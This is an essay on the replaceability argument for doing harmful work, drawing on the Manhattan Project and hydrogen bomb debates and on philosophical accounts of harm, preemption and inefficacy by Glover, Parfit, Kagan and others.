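Grace thinks that people who worry about AI tend to treat any delay that cannot last for ever as no delay at all. This is a mistake. Suppose, for example, that ten companies are each trying to develop a pesticide that is dangerous to farm workers, and each independently has a 5% chance a year of succeeding. The average wait for the first success is 1/(10 × 0.05), or two years. If one company withdraws, the average wait rises to 1/(9 × 0.05), or about 2.2 years. The pesticide is still certain to arrive, but nearly three months later on average. If five companies withdraw together, the average delay is two years.

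As with the rival product that arrives six months late, the delay prevents harm only if the harm does not also end later. Suppose the pesticide will poison workers until scientists develop an antidote. If they can work from laboratory samples, delaying the pesticide will not delay the antidote, so fewer workers will be poisoned. But if they can learn only by treating poisoned workers, the antidote will be late as well.

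The second assumption underlies an argument Grace reports, that the most useful AI safety work has to wait until dangerous systems nearly exist. Nuclear power gives the assumption some support. Korzekwa thinks that building fewer plants also slowed the industry's progress in making them safe.

People also die when something useful is delayed. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930 alone, bacterial diseases killed about 300,000 Americans.

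## The atomic and hydrogen bomb projects

Many of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb expected Germany to build one if they did not hurry. Four years after the war, some of them made the same prediction about the Soviet Union and the hydrogen bomb. Both rivals worked in secret, so the Americans had to guess at their progress, but historians have since learned a good deal about both programmes.

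An arms race differs from the trade in coal or tear gas because one side's weapons add to the other's instead of replacing them. If Britain refuses to sell tear gas and the United States fills the order, the buyer ends up with the same number of canisters, whereas the world has two arsenals instead of one if the United States and Germany both build atomic bombs. The physicists who pointed to Germany hoped that an American bomb would deter Hitler from using his, so they were not claiming that their own work would make no difference. Their argument is closer to self-defence than to the usual argument from replaceability, but it still depends on the premise that someone else will build the weapon, because otherwise there is nothing to deter.

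### The race with Germany

The Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium atom in December 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, had been thinking since 1933 about a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split others. In early 1939 he and several other physicists found that uranium gave off enough neutrons when it split to make a chain reaction look possible.

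Szilard first asked physicists in America, Britain and France to keep their results secret so that Germany could not use them. The attempt failed when Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway. In August Szilard helped draft the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt about atomic bombs. The letter's evidence about Germany was thin. Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and scientists in Berlin were repeating American uranium experiments at an institute that employed a senior German official's son.

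The guess was still a good one, since the German army started a uranium project that year and recruited Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's leading physicists. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had moved to Liverpool, had the same worry as Szilard. The Independent quotes him as later writing that he feared someone would put the idea into practice but that "the thought that I would do it did not occur". He eventually decided to work on a bomb because he thought only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using one.

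This reasoning held even if a German bomb was unlikely. A 10% chance that Hitler would be the only leader with atomic bombs was still a strong argument for having some too. But a fear that can be justified by so little evidence is also hard to dispel, because someone has to show that the chance has fallen almost to zero.

Germany had given up on a wartime bomb by the summer of 1942, just as the United States began to spend heavily on one. By the beginning of that year the German army had decided that atomic weapons would come too late to affect the war. In June Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who did not order an industrial programme, and German physicists continued a modest effort to build a reactor. That summer the US Army took over the American work, which became known as the Manhattan Project and would employ more than 100,000 people and cost about $2 billion.

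The Americans did not know this. The Federation of American Scientists (1994), a group that atomic scientists founded after the war, reports that British scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany was not going to get a bomb. The British seem to have made little effort to tell their American colleagues, who did not accept what they heard. The federation suggests that, with Hitler still undefeated, the British may understandably have put their national interests first.

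General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, sent a team to Europe to find out how close Germany was to building a bomb. The team, known as the Alsos mission, followed the Allied armies, questioning scientists and seizing papers. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers of one of Heisenberg's colleagues and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one.

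The replacement premise was therefore reasonable in 1939 and still reasonable in 1942, although it had just become false. By late 1943, anyone who had seen the British evidence had reason to doubt it. By the end of 1944, the people in charge knew it was no longer a reason to continue.

### Why almost everyone stayed

Rotblat arrived at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, in early 1944. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 article, he recalls a dinner that March at which Groves remarked that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Thousands of Russians were then dying every day fighting Germany, and Rotblat felt that an ally was being betrayed. He also saw how long the work was taking the Americans, even with all their resources, which made it unlikely that Germany would finish first. He stayed for the time being because the Germans might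 still find "a shortcut", according to an interview quoted in the biographical study *Joseph Rotblat*. When he heard towards the end of the year that Germany had abandoned its project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

*Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, describes Rotblat as the only scientist to leave the project for moral reasons. Yet many others had worked on it mainly because they feared Germany. Rotblat asked some of them, then and later, why they had not left too. The most common answer was curiosity about whether the calculations were right, and these scientists thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Others were willing to wait even longer because they thought a quick end to the war with Japan would save many American lives. A third group agreed that the project should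 have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these three groups were a minority, and that most of the scientists had no moral scruples and were content to let others decide.

He was recalling these conversations after forty years, and because he had left the project, he was not an impartial judge of those who stayed. But none of the answers he reports depends on a rival building a bomb. Saving American lives was a serious reason, and it would have been one even if no other country had been pursuing the weapon. The project continued with hardly a pause after losing the premise that had persuaded many people to join, because they had acquired other reasons to work on it.

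Security rules made the change easier to overlook. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos confronted Rotblat's superior, James Chadwick, with a file of spying allegations against Rotblat. Rotblat showed that much of it was invented. The chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade Rotblat to discuss his reasons for leaving with anyone, so Rotblat agreed to say that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His colleagues therefore did not hear the best argument for leaving from the only person who had acted on it.

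J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, described the scientists' motives in a farewell speech in November 1945, which the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reproduces. One was fear that the enemy would build the bomb first. Another was the feeling that atomic weapons had a better chance of leading to "a reasonable solution" in the United States than anywhere else, which is a version of "better us than them". Oppenheimer said that he believed all these reasons and had probably given them all himself, but that ultimately they had done the job because it was "an organic necessity" for scientists.

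Oppenheimer was more blunt in 1954, at a hearing on whether he could keep his security clearance. He testified that when you see something "technically sweet", you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after you have succeeded. He said this was how it had been with the atomic bomb. He was defending himself and explaining his changing views on the hydrogen bomb, but he had told a friendly audience much the same thing nine years earlier, so the remark was probably not a slip.

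If scientists could not stop themselves, that would be some reason to expect a rival's scientists to succeed, though Germany is a counterexample. Heisenberg and his colleagues stayed interested in uranium throughout the war, but their government would not pay for the factories a bomb required.

### The Franck Report and the Szilard petition

By the spring of 1945 the scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory had finished most of their work and had time to think about what came next. In a June report, a committee under James Franck, a German refugee and Nobel laureate, argued that secrecy could protect America's lead for only a few years and that only an international agreement could give lasting protection. The committee warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust such an agreement required. It proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other countries in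 a desert or on a barren island.

The Franck Report also predicted that others would build the bomb, but drew the opposite conclusion. It argued that if rivals could soon copy the weapon, the United States had all the more reason to seek an agreement while no other country had the bomb.

The government asked four senior physicists, Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, about demonstrating the bomb. They replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war, and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Oppenheimer also favoured military use because he, like many others, thought that only using the bomb on Japan would make the public understand the danger well enough to prevent a later nuclear war. He may have been right, and a demonstration might have failed. But the physicists answered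 within days, and nobody tried to design a demonstration that might work.

Szilard, who had done as much as anyone to start the project, then wrote a petition to President Harry Truman. The signatories said that they had feared a German atomic attack and that Germany's defeat had removed this danger. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Seventy scientists signed the final version, dated 17 July 1945, but Truman probably never saw it.

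The first atomic explosion took place at Alamogordo, New Mexico, on 16 July, and the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. Scientists who had put off the moral debate until they knew whether the bomb worked therefore had only three weeks to hold it. They had also lost their bargaining power, since the government could now use the weapon without further help from most of them.

### Was the Soviet atomic bomb a reply?

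Stalin's government set up a special committee on atomic energy on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima. Soviet physicists had already been working on uranium on a small scale, but the country's highest priority then became an atomic bomb "to counter the American nuclear power", according to AIP's *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. Many Soviet physicists gave the same reason for joining as the Americans had. In a memoir reviewed by Science for Peace, the physicist Evgeny Feinberg wrote that most of them thought the world would be unsafe if only one power had the weapon.

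The Manhattan Project gave the Soviet Union a design for the bomb as well as a motive to build one. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist at Los Alamos, passed the project's secrets to Soviet intelligence. According to Goncharov, in *The Race Accelerates*, the first Soviet bomb duplicated the one the Americans had dropped on Nagasaki. The Soviet Union tested it in August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test.

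The Soviet Union would probably have built a bomb eventually even if the Americans had not, because its physicists were good and fission was public knowledge. But the country would have had no proof that such a weapon worked, no stolen design and much less reason to hurry after a ruinous war. The Manhattan Project therefore did much to fulfil any prediction made in 1944 that the Soviets would build the bomb anyway.

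### The hydrogen bomb debate of 1949

The Soviet test shocked Washington, although American scientists had estimated in 1945 that the Soviet Union would need four or five years to build a bomb. The test revived a proposal for a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb or "Super". A hydrogen bomb uses the explosion of an atomic bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to make light atoms fuse. Adding fuel makes the explosion bigger, with no upper limit.

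The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee, a panel of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer, whether to start an "all-out" effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The committee met at the end of October, and all eight members present opposed the effort, even though they thought a determined one had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years (General Advisory Committee, 1949). Their report also recommended making more atomic bombs for battlefield use and continuing work on "boosting" them with a small amount of fusion fuel, so they did not oppose nuclear weapons in general.

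Six members, including Oppenheimer, said that the United States should renounce the Super without conditions, because it might become "a weapon of genocide". They answered the argument that the Russians might build one by saying that an American Super would not deter the Russians from doing so, and that if the Russians ever used theirs, the United States could retaliate with comparable effect from its large stock of atomic bombs. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* records that when a lawyer asked Oppenheimer in 1954 whether this meant opposing only a crash effort, he replied that it "opposed the program".

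In a separate statement, Fermi and I. I. Rabi called the Super "an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. This was close to a conditional commitment, and they thought it could work without inspectors. The General Advisory Committee had explained that only a test explosion could show whether a design worked, and Fermi and Rabi thought other countries could very probably detect such a test from a distance. A government that broke the pledge would therefore probably be detected before it had a proven weapon.

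The leading advocates of the Super were Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born physicist who had worked on the idea for years, and Lawrence, who ran a large laboratory at Berkeley. Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory they later helped to establish, summarises their side in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). They thought that Soviet success was only a matter of time, that giving up the Super would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender, and that building it was morally no different from building any other weapon. Teller also had personal reasons to fear Stalin, whose police had jailed Teller's friend, the physicist Lev Landau, in 1938.

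Truman sided with the advocates on 31 January 1950. Gordon Arneson, an official who was in the room, recalled that Truman asked whether the Russians could do it. When his advisers said yes, he replied that in that case the United States had no choice. But Fermi and Rabi had described another choice. The Russians' ability to build the bomb also did not show that they would build it regardless of what America did, or that they would build it as soon if America did not.

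### York's two alternative worlds

York tried to work out what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice and the Soviet Union had ignored his example. In both of his scenarios, the Americans go on improving their atomic bombs. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tests a bomb that gets part of its energy from fusion, as it really did, and the United States detects this and starts a crash programme of its own. York puts the first test of a true Super, with an explosive power of millions of tons of TNT, at these dates:

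| | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First American test** | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
| **First Soviet test** | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

In the worst case, the Soviet Union would have been ahead by about five months. York thinks this would hardly have mattered, because a country typically needs several years to build a large stock of weapons after a successful test, and the United States had more factories. It also had atomic bombs, including one it tested in 1952 with the force of 500,000 tons of TNT. The Soviet bomb of August 1953 was probably less powerful.

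York thinks a Soviet delay would have been more likely, because the American tests helped the Soviets. The tests showed that a much better design existed, and their fallout may have contained clues about it. At best, he suggests, both countries might still have lacked a Super when Dwight Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev were in power, and the two leaders might have agreed to ban it. He thinks the chance of this was much less than even, but worth a small risk.

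York wrote with hindsight, but the committee had made the same argument about retaliation in 1949, so it was available to Truman. York's case is weaker on political effects, because he measures the danger mainly in bombs and dates. If the Soviet Union had exploded a Super first, even by five months, American allies might have panicked and Stalin's successors might have become bolder.

### Sakharov's testimony

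Andrei Sakharov, the leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later a dissident, sided with Teller. In 1989 he wrote that Stalin and Lavrenti Beria, the police chief who ran the nuclear project, already understood the weapon's potential and would not have given it up under any circumstances. They would have seen an American pause as a trick or as a sign of stupidity or weakness, and would have pressed on either way. The historian Gorelik (2020) quotes this in *"Different minds" in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story* and thinks that events proved Teller closer to the truth than many of his colleagues. Sakharov also dismissed Fermi and Rabi's suggestion of an agreement, according to *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990).

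Sakharov knew the Soviet programme from the inside, but he was 27 when he joined it in 1948 and had no part in Stalin's decisions. Gorelik himself points out that Sakharov did not know of some of the most important documents. Sakharov may also have naturally sympathised with Teller, whose position most resembled his own. In *Sakharov in His Own Words*, a review of his memoirs, his friends Eisenhower and Sagdeev find no repentance for the bomb and a clear preference for Teller over Oppenheimer.

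The archives that opened after his death support him on one important point. In *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, Goncharov, a Soviet weapons physicist who drew on records that foreign scholars could not see, shows that the Soviet government ordered work on a hydrogen bomb on 10 June 1948, almost twenty months before Truman's decision. York had believed that both countries began high-priority programmes at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950. By the autumn of 1948, Sakharov had thought of the Layer Cake design, which became the bomb of August 1953.

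The same records also show what had prompted the order. In March 1948 Fuchs gave a Soviet agent a detailed description of American work on the Super. Stalin and Beria received a translation in April, and Goncharov writes that the Soviet leaders took it as direct evidence of potential major advances by the United States. In fact the Super had never had a high priority in America and had produced no practical result. Less than two years later, the Americans in turn began racing a Soviet programme, though according to Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* they had no information about it until August 1953. By acting on its prediction about the other, each side helped to make that prediction true.

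After that, American decisions and tests repeatedly affected the pace of Soviet work. Goncharov records that Beria's committee met to discuss the hydrogen bomb within four days of Truman's directive, and that on 26 February 1950 the Soviet government set a target date of 1954 for a full-scale device. A month after the American test of November 1952, Beria told his scientists to "marshal every effort". A much larger American explosion in March 1954 convinced them that an effective design existed and had to have two stages, with an atomic bomb compressing a separate charge of fusion fuel. They worked out how to do this in March and April, and tested the design in November 1955.

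This evidence supports York's view of the timing, though less decisively than he hoped. Soviet physicists had been looking for a two-stage design since 1952, before the first American test, and had given up on their main alternative by the beginning of 1954. They might have found the design without the Americans' example, but later. They seem to have learned nothing of interest from the fallout. They also had their own motive for building a hydrogen bomb. In July 1950 their scientific council considered a very powerful atomic bomb but concluded that it could not replace the hydrogen bomb, partly because only the hydrogen bomb would show that they had harnessed a new and virtually unlimited source of energy.

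York and Sakharov can both be largely right, because they were answering different questions. Sakharov claims that the Soviet Union would have built the bomb anyway, which is the replacement premise. York claims that it would probably have done so later and that America could safely have waited to see. Fermi and Rabi's proposal did not depend on trusting Stalin, because if he had rejected or broken the pledge, the United States could have started its own programme. It would have lost some time but kept its ability to retaliate.

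### How hard was the discovery?

The Americans disagreed about how soon a rival could succeed. Early American designs for the Super did not work. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found one that did, and Oppenheimer was referring to it when he spoke of something "technically sweet". He testified that if the committee had known in 1949 what it learned in 1951, he could not imagine its report having the same tone.

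Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, argued in 1952 that Teller's discovery was largely accidental and that probably no other scientist in the United States could have made it. He thought the secrets Fuchs had stolen would lead the Soviets to the same dead end the Americans had reached, and that a public American effort would "force the Russians even more into developing this weapon". Teller replied that his idea was a fairly slight modification of ideas people at Los Alamos had known in 1946. Gorelik recounts that in 1954 Bethe called the invention "a stroke of genius", while Teller said it was neither a great nor a brilliant achievement.

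Teller insisted that anybody could have invented the hydrogen bomb, because his case for urgency depended on its being easy to invent. Bethe, a critic of the project, called Teller a genius, and his own case for restraint depended on the invention being hard. The Soviet records partly support both men. Bethe was right about the stolen secrets. Soviet physicists spent years on the failed American design, and although Fuchs had also given them the idea of using radiation to compress the fuel, they did not see its importance. Teller was right that others could make the discovery, since Sakharov and his colleagues made it three years after he did. *Sakharov's H-bomb* cites the three-year gap between corresponding tests to reject the familiar claim that the Soviets were only ten months behind. The Soviets also knew that the Americans had succeeded, so three years is a low estimate of how long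 they would have needed alone.

### Who checked

The Manhattan Project at least investigated its rival. Groves sent the Alsos mission to find out whether Germany had a bomb, and the mission found that it did not. But no one had decided beforehand what to do in that case, so the finding changed one physicist's plans and little else.

In 1950 the Americans had less evidence about their rival but a better way to get it. They had detected the Soviet atomic test of 1949 with a monitoring system that Lewis Strauss, one of the Super's strongest supporters, had pressed the government to set up. Without it, Holloway notes, the test might have remained a secret. Truman would have learned from the same kind of monitoring when the Soviets were getting close to a hydrogen bomb. It could not have detected the work they began in 1948, so he had good reason to suspect that such work was going on. But he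 could have waited for the first hydrogen bomb test without knowing about every laboratory.

In 1952, when the government had its last chance to wait, a State Department panel under Oppenheimer urged it to postpone the first test of the new hydrogen bomb design. The United States exploded the device in the Marshall Islands that November, nine months before the Soviet Union first tested a bomb that used fusion.

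## Whether harm that would have happened anyway is still harm

When Dow lost its napalm contract in 1969, American Electric took over so smoothly that the change probably spared few people, if any. Such complete replacement seems to be rare. When it does happen, though, the replacement and equivalence premises are true. Anyone who still thinks the work was wrong will then usually have to dispute the difference premise, which is that an act is wrong only to the extent that it makes the outcome worse than refraining would.

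Much of that premise's appeal comes from a popular view of harm, the counterfactual comparative account. On this view, an event harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off had the event not occurred (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, 2023, *Plural harm*). *Harm* (Hanna, 2015) makes the comparison more exact by comparing how the person actually fares with how they fare in the possible world closest to ours in which the event does not happen. A driver who knocks over a cyclist and breaks her leg has harmed her, because in the closest world without the collision she rides home.

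### Two assassins

Suppose two assassins, Adams and Brown, are separately hunting the same man. Adams shoots him dead. A minute later Brown, who hasn't noticed, fires into the body. If Adams had stayed at home, Brown's bullet would have killed the man. Carlson and colleagues use a case like this against the counterfactual account. On that account, Adams harmed the victim only by depriving him of one more minute of life, and Brown did him no harm because he was already dead.

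This is preemption, in which one cause produces a harm that a backup cause would otherwise have produced. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, writes that this problem has led some philosophers to suggest abandoning the counterfactual account, and perhaps the notion of harm altogether.

In overdetermination, both causes take effect. If Adams and Brown shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, he would have died without Adams's shot and also without Brown's. The account then implies that neither of them harmed him.

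A replaceable firm is usually in Adams's position, except that its rival never acts, because a company that loses an order does not make the sale. Overdetermination would require two deliveries, as when two countries each sell a police force enough tear gas to clear the same square. Philip Hammond was describing preemption, since he said that Hong Kong could buy its gas from the United States, not that it already had.

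On the counterfactual account, a weapons maker probably harms people even if the death toll is no higher than it would have been with a replacement. Like MacAskill's wheat speculator, it will probably hurt different people from those its replacement would have hurt, and its own victims would have been better off if it had refused. The difference premise leaves out this harm because it concerns only the total outcome.

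### Causes and sufficient sets

One way to show that Adams harmed his victim is to point out that he caused the death and Brown did not. On the causal account, which *What it means for an event to harm* defends in one version, harming people means causing them to be worse off. But "worse off" needs a baseline, and if the baseline is what would otherwise have happened, Adams again counts as having done no harm. A historical baseline instead compares the victim's condition with his condition beforehand. That works for a man who was alive until Adams shot him, but it works badly for a patient whose carer hides her medicine so that she stays ill instead of recovering. She is no worse off than before, yet the carer has surely harmed her.

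Even when it is clear who caused a harm, what would have happened otherwise can still matter to whether causing it was justified. A surgeon who amputates a gangrenous foot causes the patient to lose it, and her justification is that the patient would otherwise have died. A producer could similarly admit causing deaths and argue that the alternative was no better. But the patient benefits from the operation, whereas the producer's victims gain nothing from being killed by its product instead of another company's.

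Lawyers faced the same problem long ago. Courts usually ask whether the damage would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. If two people separately start fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it, this test wrongly implies that neither person caused the damage. The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a test called NESS, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it belongs to some set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the result, and the set would not have been enough without it. Each fire, together with dry timber and wind, was enough to burn down the house, but the timber and wind alone were not, so each fire was a cause.

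The test also seems to give the result that Adams caused the death and Brown did not. Brown's bullet could belong to a set of conditions sufficient for death only if the target was still alive when it arrived, and he was not. One objection is that this answer relies on knowing that Adams had already killed the man, which is the sort of fact the test was supposed to establish. The problem is clearer when a victim drinks two fatal poisons and one works faster, because we have to know which poison stopped his heart before we can say which set was complete.

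A replaceable producer easily passes the NESS test for causation. Its gas, the police officers' orders and the crowd in the square were together enough to injure people, and the other conditions would not have been enough without the gas. The rival's gas stayed in a warehouse, so it was not part of any such set. But the firm that made the metal for the canisters and the lorry driver who delivered them also count as causes, and the test doesn't determine which contributors acted wrongly. In *Why Making No Difference Makes No Moral Difference*, Tiefensee tries to build a moral argument on a close relative of the test, J. L. Mackie's INUS account, for cases in which more people contribute than the result requires. Any such argument needs a further principle to distinguish the gas company from the lorry driver.

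Other philosophers keep the comparison but restrict it. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* proposes comparing what happened only with alternatives relevant to the question a situation raises. If the question is whether the regime should have tear gas at all, the right comparison is with the regime having no gas, and it doesn't matter that a rival would have supplied it. The risk is that someone who already thinks the firm guilty will choose a question that supports that verdict.

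A newer and broader objection to the counterfactual account comes from Adam Wingårdh, whose paper is summarised in LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026). He argues that the account gets most ordinary harms wrong, because it is usually neither true that the victim would have been better off nor true that the victim would not have been. This would also undermine the replaceability defence, because the producer's claim that the victims would have been no better off is a counterfactual of the same kind and so would rarely be true.

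### Acts that harm together

Derek Parfit suggested in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. Suppose two assassins, Adams and Brown, shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. He would have been better off if neither had fired, so together they harmed him. Parfit's suggestion lets philosophers keep the counterfactual account of harm and still fault both assassins.

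The suggestion needs a limit on what may go in the set. The man would also have been better off if Adams had not fired, Brown had not fired and a nearby blackbird had not sung. One remedy is to require that no smaller part of the set passes the same test, which excludes the blackbird. But Carlson and colleagues show that this excludes too much. In one of their cases, two people inject a victim with different substances, each harmless alone and deadly in combination. The victim would have survived without either one of the injections. Each injection therefore passes the test by itself, so the pair does not count as harming him together, even though the two people clearly do.

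The remedy also counts people who had no part in the harm. If Brown shoots a man whom another assassin has already killed, the man would have been better off had neither fired, but removing only one shot would not have saved him. The remedy therefore places Brown in the set that harmed the man, even though he had no part in the death. Carlson and colleagues conclude that comparisons with what would have happened cannot capture what it is to affect somebody for the worse, however many acts one compares at once.

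A replaceable firm raises a more basic difficulty. If the rival never sells anything, the set has to consist of the firm's sale and the rival's readiness to sell. This pair meets Parfit's test, because the victims would have been better off without both but no better off without only one. Yet it is odd to treat a company that sold nothing as half of what harmed them. Parfit's idea fits an industry in which many firms sell to the same regime much better than it fits one firm and an idle competitor. Even in such an industry, it implies only that the firms together did harm, and a separate argument about the duties of groups is needed to establish what each firm should have done.

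### The bandits and the beans

Consequentialists can instead ask whether acts that seem to make no difference really make none. Glover opened this discussion in 1975 with his example of the weapons scientist. He saw that a hired killer or a police force's chief torturer could use the scientist's excuse too, since somebody is always willing to do those jobs. Most people would not take the excuse seriously from a torturer, but Glover thought it very hard for anyone who judges decisions mainly by their consequences to refute.

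He separated this excuse from another, that one's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village of a hundred people, and each steals a different villager's lunch. The following week they have moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes one bean from every villager's bowl. Each bowl contains a hundred beans, and nobody can notice the loss of one. The villagers still lose their entire lunch, but every bandit can say that he did no villager any noticeable harm.

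Glover answers with the principle of divisibility. When harm is a matter of degree, a contribution too small to notice counts as a fraction of the noticeable harm, not as zero. Each bandit took a hundred beans, so each is responsible for the loss of one lunch. Glover does not apply the principle to elections, where a sharp line separates winning from losing and a surplus vote changes nothing.

The principle refutes the bandits' excuse but not the scientist's, as a small change to the story shows. Suppose a 101st bandit is waiting outside the village and will take the place of anyone who drops out. A bandit with scruples now knows that if he goes home, the villagers will still lose the same 10,000 beans. He can calculate his share of the harm by dividing it by a hundred, but he can't learn from that whether refusing would save the villagers any beans.

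Asking "what if everyone did that?" is less helpful than it seems. Glover follows the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that a full description of an act must include whatever affects its consequences. The scientist should therefore ask what would happen if every qualified biologist accepted such a job whenever somebody equally good would otherwise take it. The same research would go on, so the question gives him the same answer as considering his own act alone. Leaving other people's behaviour out of the description changes the answer but can lead to terrible decisions. A country that asked only what would happen if everyone disarmed might disarm alone and be destroyed.

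Glover puts more weight on side effects, especially those he calls spirals, where the number of people doing something affects how many others do it. When people start selling a currency, confidence in it falls and more people sell. Refusals to do weapons research might spread in the same way. Suppose five chemists could do a job and one refuses. If each of the other four has an even chance of accepting, the chance that they all refuse is about 6%. If the first refusal lowers each one's chance of accepting to 30%, the chance that they all refuse rises to 24%.

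People usually cannot tell where a spiral will begin, and Glover concedes that side effects do not always decide the question. He imagines a scientist with no influence among his colleagues, a large family to support and little hope of other work. Taking the job could then have better consequences on balance than refusing it. Glover also warns against the tempting compromise of taking the job and working as slowly as possible without being sacked, because someone who has to lie at work every day may find it hard to stay honest elsewhere.

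Another possible objection to leaving a job to others is that it is unfair. If six men are needed to push a car uphill and eight offer to help, one who slips away makes the rest push harder. Glover thinks this is unfair, but he thinks a person who doesn't vote in a safe seat burdens nobody. An objection from Pomona College is that unfairness may be bad even when it burdens nobody else. Either way, the fairness objection applies to arms suppliers mainly when some of them have already stopped selling. A firm that takes over their orders profits from their sacrifice and cancels its effect.

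### The chance of triggering a large harm

Shelly Kagan thinks that many "no difference" cases are misdescribed. In Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, the main example is a shopper buying a factory-farmed chicken. The butcher does not order a new bird every time he sells one. He waits until he has sold 25 and then orders another crate of 25. A shopper therefore has a 24 in 25 chance of making no difference and a 1 in 25 chance of causing the farm to raise and kill 25 more chickens. The expected effect of buying one chicken is

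1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken.

More generally, suppose n people act, exactly one of them triggers a harm B, and their acts produce benefits worth g in total. Each person's act has an expected value of g/n − B/n, which is negative whenever the harm is greater than the benefits. So if it would be better for all n people to refrain, each has a reason to refrain, even though all but one will turn out to have made no difference to the harm.

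Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, replies that an act's average effect can differ greatly from its expected effect. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. Kagan's reasoning would suggest that each purchase causes about one more shirt, which would require each to have a 1 in 5,000 chance of triggering the increase.

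The real chance is far smaller. If monthly sales follow a bell curve around 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500, the chance of selling exactly 18,001 is about 1 in 80 billion. The expected effect of buying a shirt is then less than a ten-millionth of a shirt. Budolfson thinks that waste in the meat industry creates similar buffers, so a consumer who knows about them should expect to make much less difference than the average. His argument depends on what the consumer knows, since someone who has no idea how close sales are to the threshold is more like Kagan's shopper than Richard's customer.

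Buffers may also be less of a problem for consequentialists than they seem. *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) argues that the best reasons for an individual consequentialist not to bother are equally reasons for consequentialists as a group not to bother. If a buffer is too large for even the whole group to exhaust, the individual and the group reach the same verdict.

Julia Nefsky also objects that some contributions could not trigger anything. In a case she adapts from Parfit, 10,000 people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart that will supply 10,000 men dying of thirst in the desert. One pint gives each man an extra ten-thousandth of a pint, less than he could notice. Kagan's defenders reply that if one more drop never relieved anyone's thirst, no number of drops could. Nefsky thinks this reply raises an ancient puzzle about vague concepts that everybody has to solve,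 and doesn't prove that a single drop matters. *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) sides with Kagan, arguing that either many contributions make very small differences or a few make large ones. According to *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), she also doubts that people have much reason to act on an extremely small chance of making a difference, or on a chance of making only a tiny one.

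Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, proposes that people can help without making a difference. She distinguishes contributions that make progress towards a result from superfluous ones. Roughly, pouring a pint into the water cart helps so long as the men might still go thirsty for lack of water, but not once the cart is full.

### Why full replacement is different

Kagan's argument and the replies to it are mostly about the chance that an act triggers a harm. Replaceability concerns what happens if the agent who would have triggered it stands aside. If p is the chance of triggering a harm H, and r is the replacement rate, the expected difference an act makes is

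p × (1 − r) × H.

Kagan shows that a small probability of triggering harm (p) can be offset by the large size of that harm (H). Budolfson replies that p is sometimes much smaller than Kagan assumes. But if the same harm would certainly have happened anyway (r = 1), the act adds no expected harm, even when p is 1 and H is enormous.

Kagan imagines a light above the butcher's counter that turns yellow when the next sale will trigger an order. A shopper who sees the yellow light knows that buying a chicken will condemn 25 more. Suppose the shop is about to close, only one chicken is left, and the customer behind her will certainly buy it if she does not. Her purchase would still trigger the order, but walking away would not save any chickens.

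Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, discusses George, the chemist in Bernard Williams's example who is offered a weapons job. Whoever accepts the job will have a large effect, so George's contribution would not be tiny. But somebody is certain to accept, and George's accepting does not make that any likelier. His accepting therefore makes no expected difference, and Venkatesh concludes that a consequentialist who sets aside all other considerations cannot condemn him.

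Venkatesh thinks such cases are common in market economies. Under a cap on carbon emissions with tradable permits, a household that uses less carbon-intensive energy may only free up permits for other firms. In the clothing industry, a factory owner who improves working conditions may lose the order to a competitor that treats its workers worse. He accepts that replacement is seldom complete, since not all emissions need permits and slower emissions may do less damage.

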